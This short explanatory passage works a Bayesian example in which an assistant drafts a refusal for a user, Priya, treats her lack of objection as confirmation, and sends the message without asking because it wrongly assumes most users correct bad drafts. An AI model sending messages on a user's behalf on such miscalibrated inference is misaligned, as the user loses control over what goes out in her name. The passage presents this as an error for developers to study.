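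If the assistant's model of the user is wrong, it can become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that Priya wants to decline, so it drafts a refusal, and she doesn't object. The assistant assumes that 90% of people correct a wrong draft and that nobody corrects a right one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants to decline is now 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 94%. This exceeds the 87.5% threshold, so the assistant sends the message without asking.

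But if only half of users correct a wrong draft, because they are in a hurry or don't read it closely, the true probability that an uncorrected draft is right is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%, and the assistant should still have asked. Planning further ahead would not prevent this mistake, because the assistant would use the same wrong assumption at every step. Its developers would have to find out how often people leave a wrong draft uncorrected.
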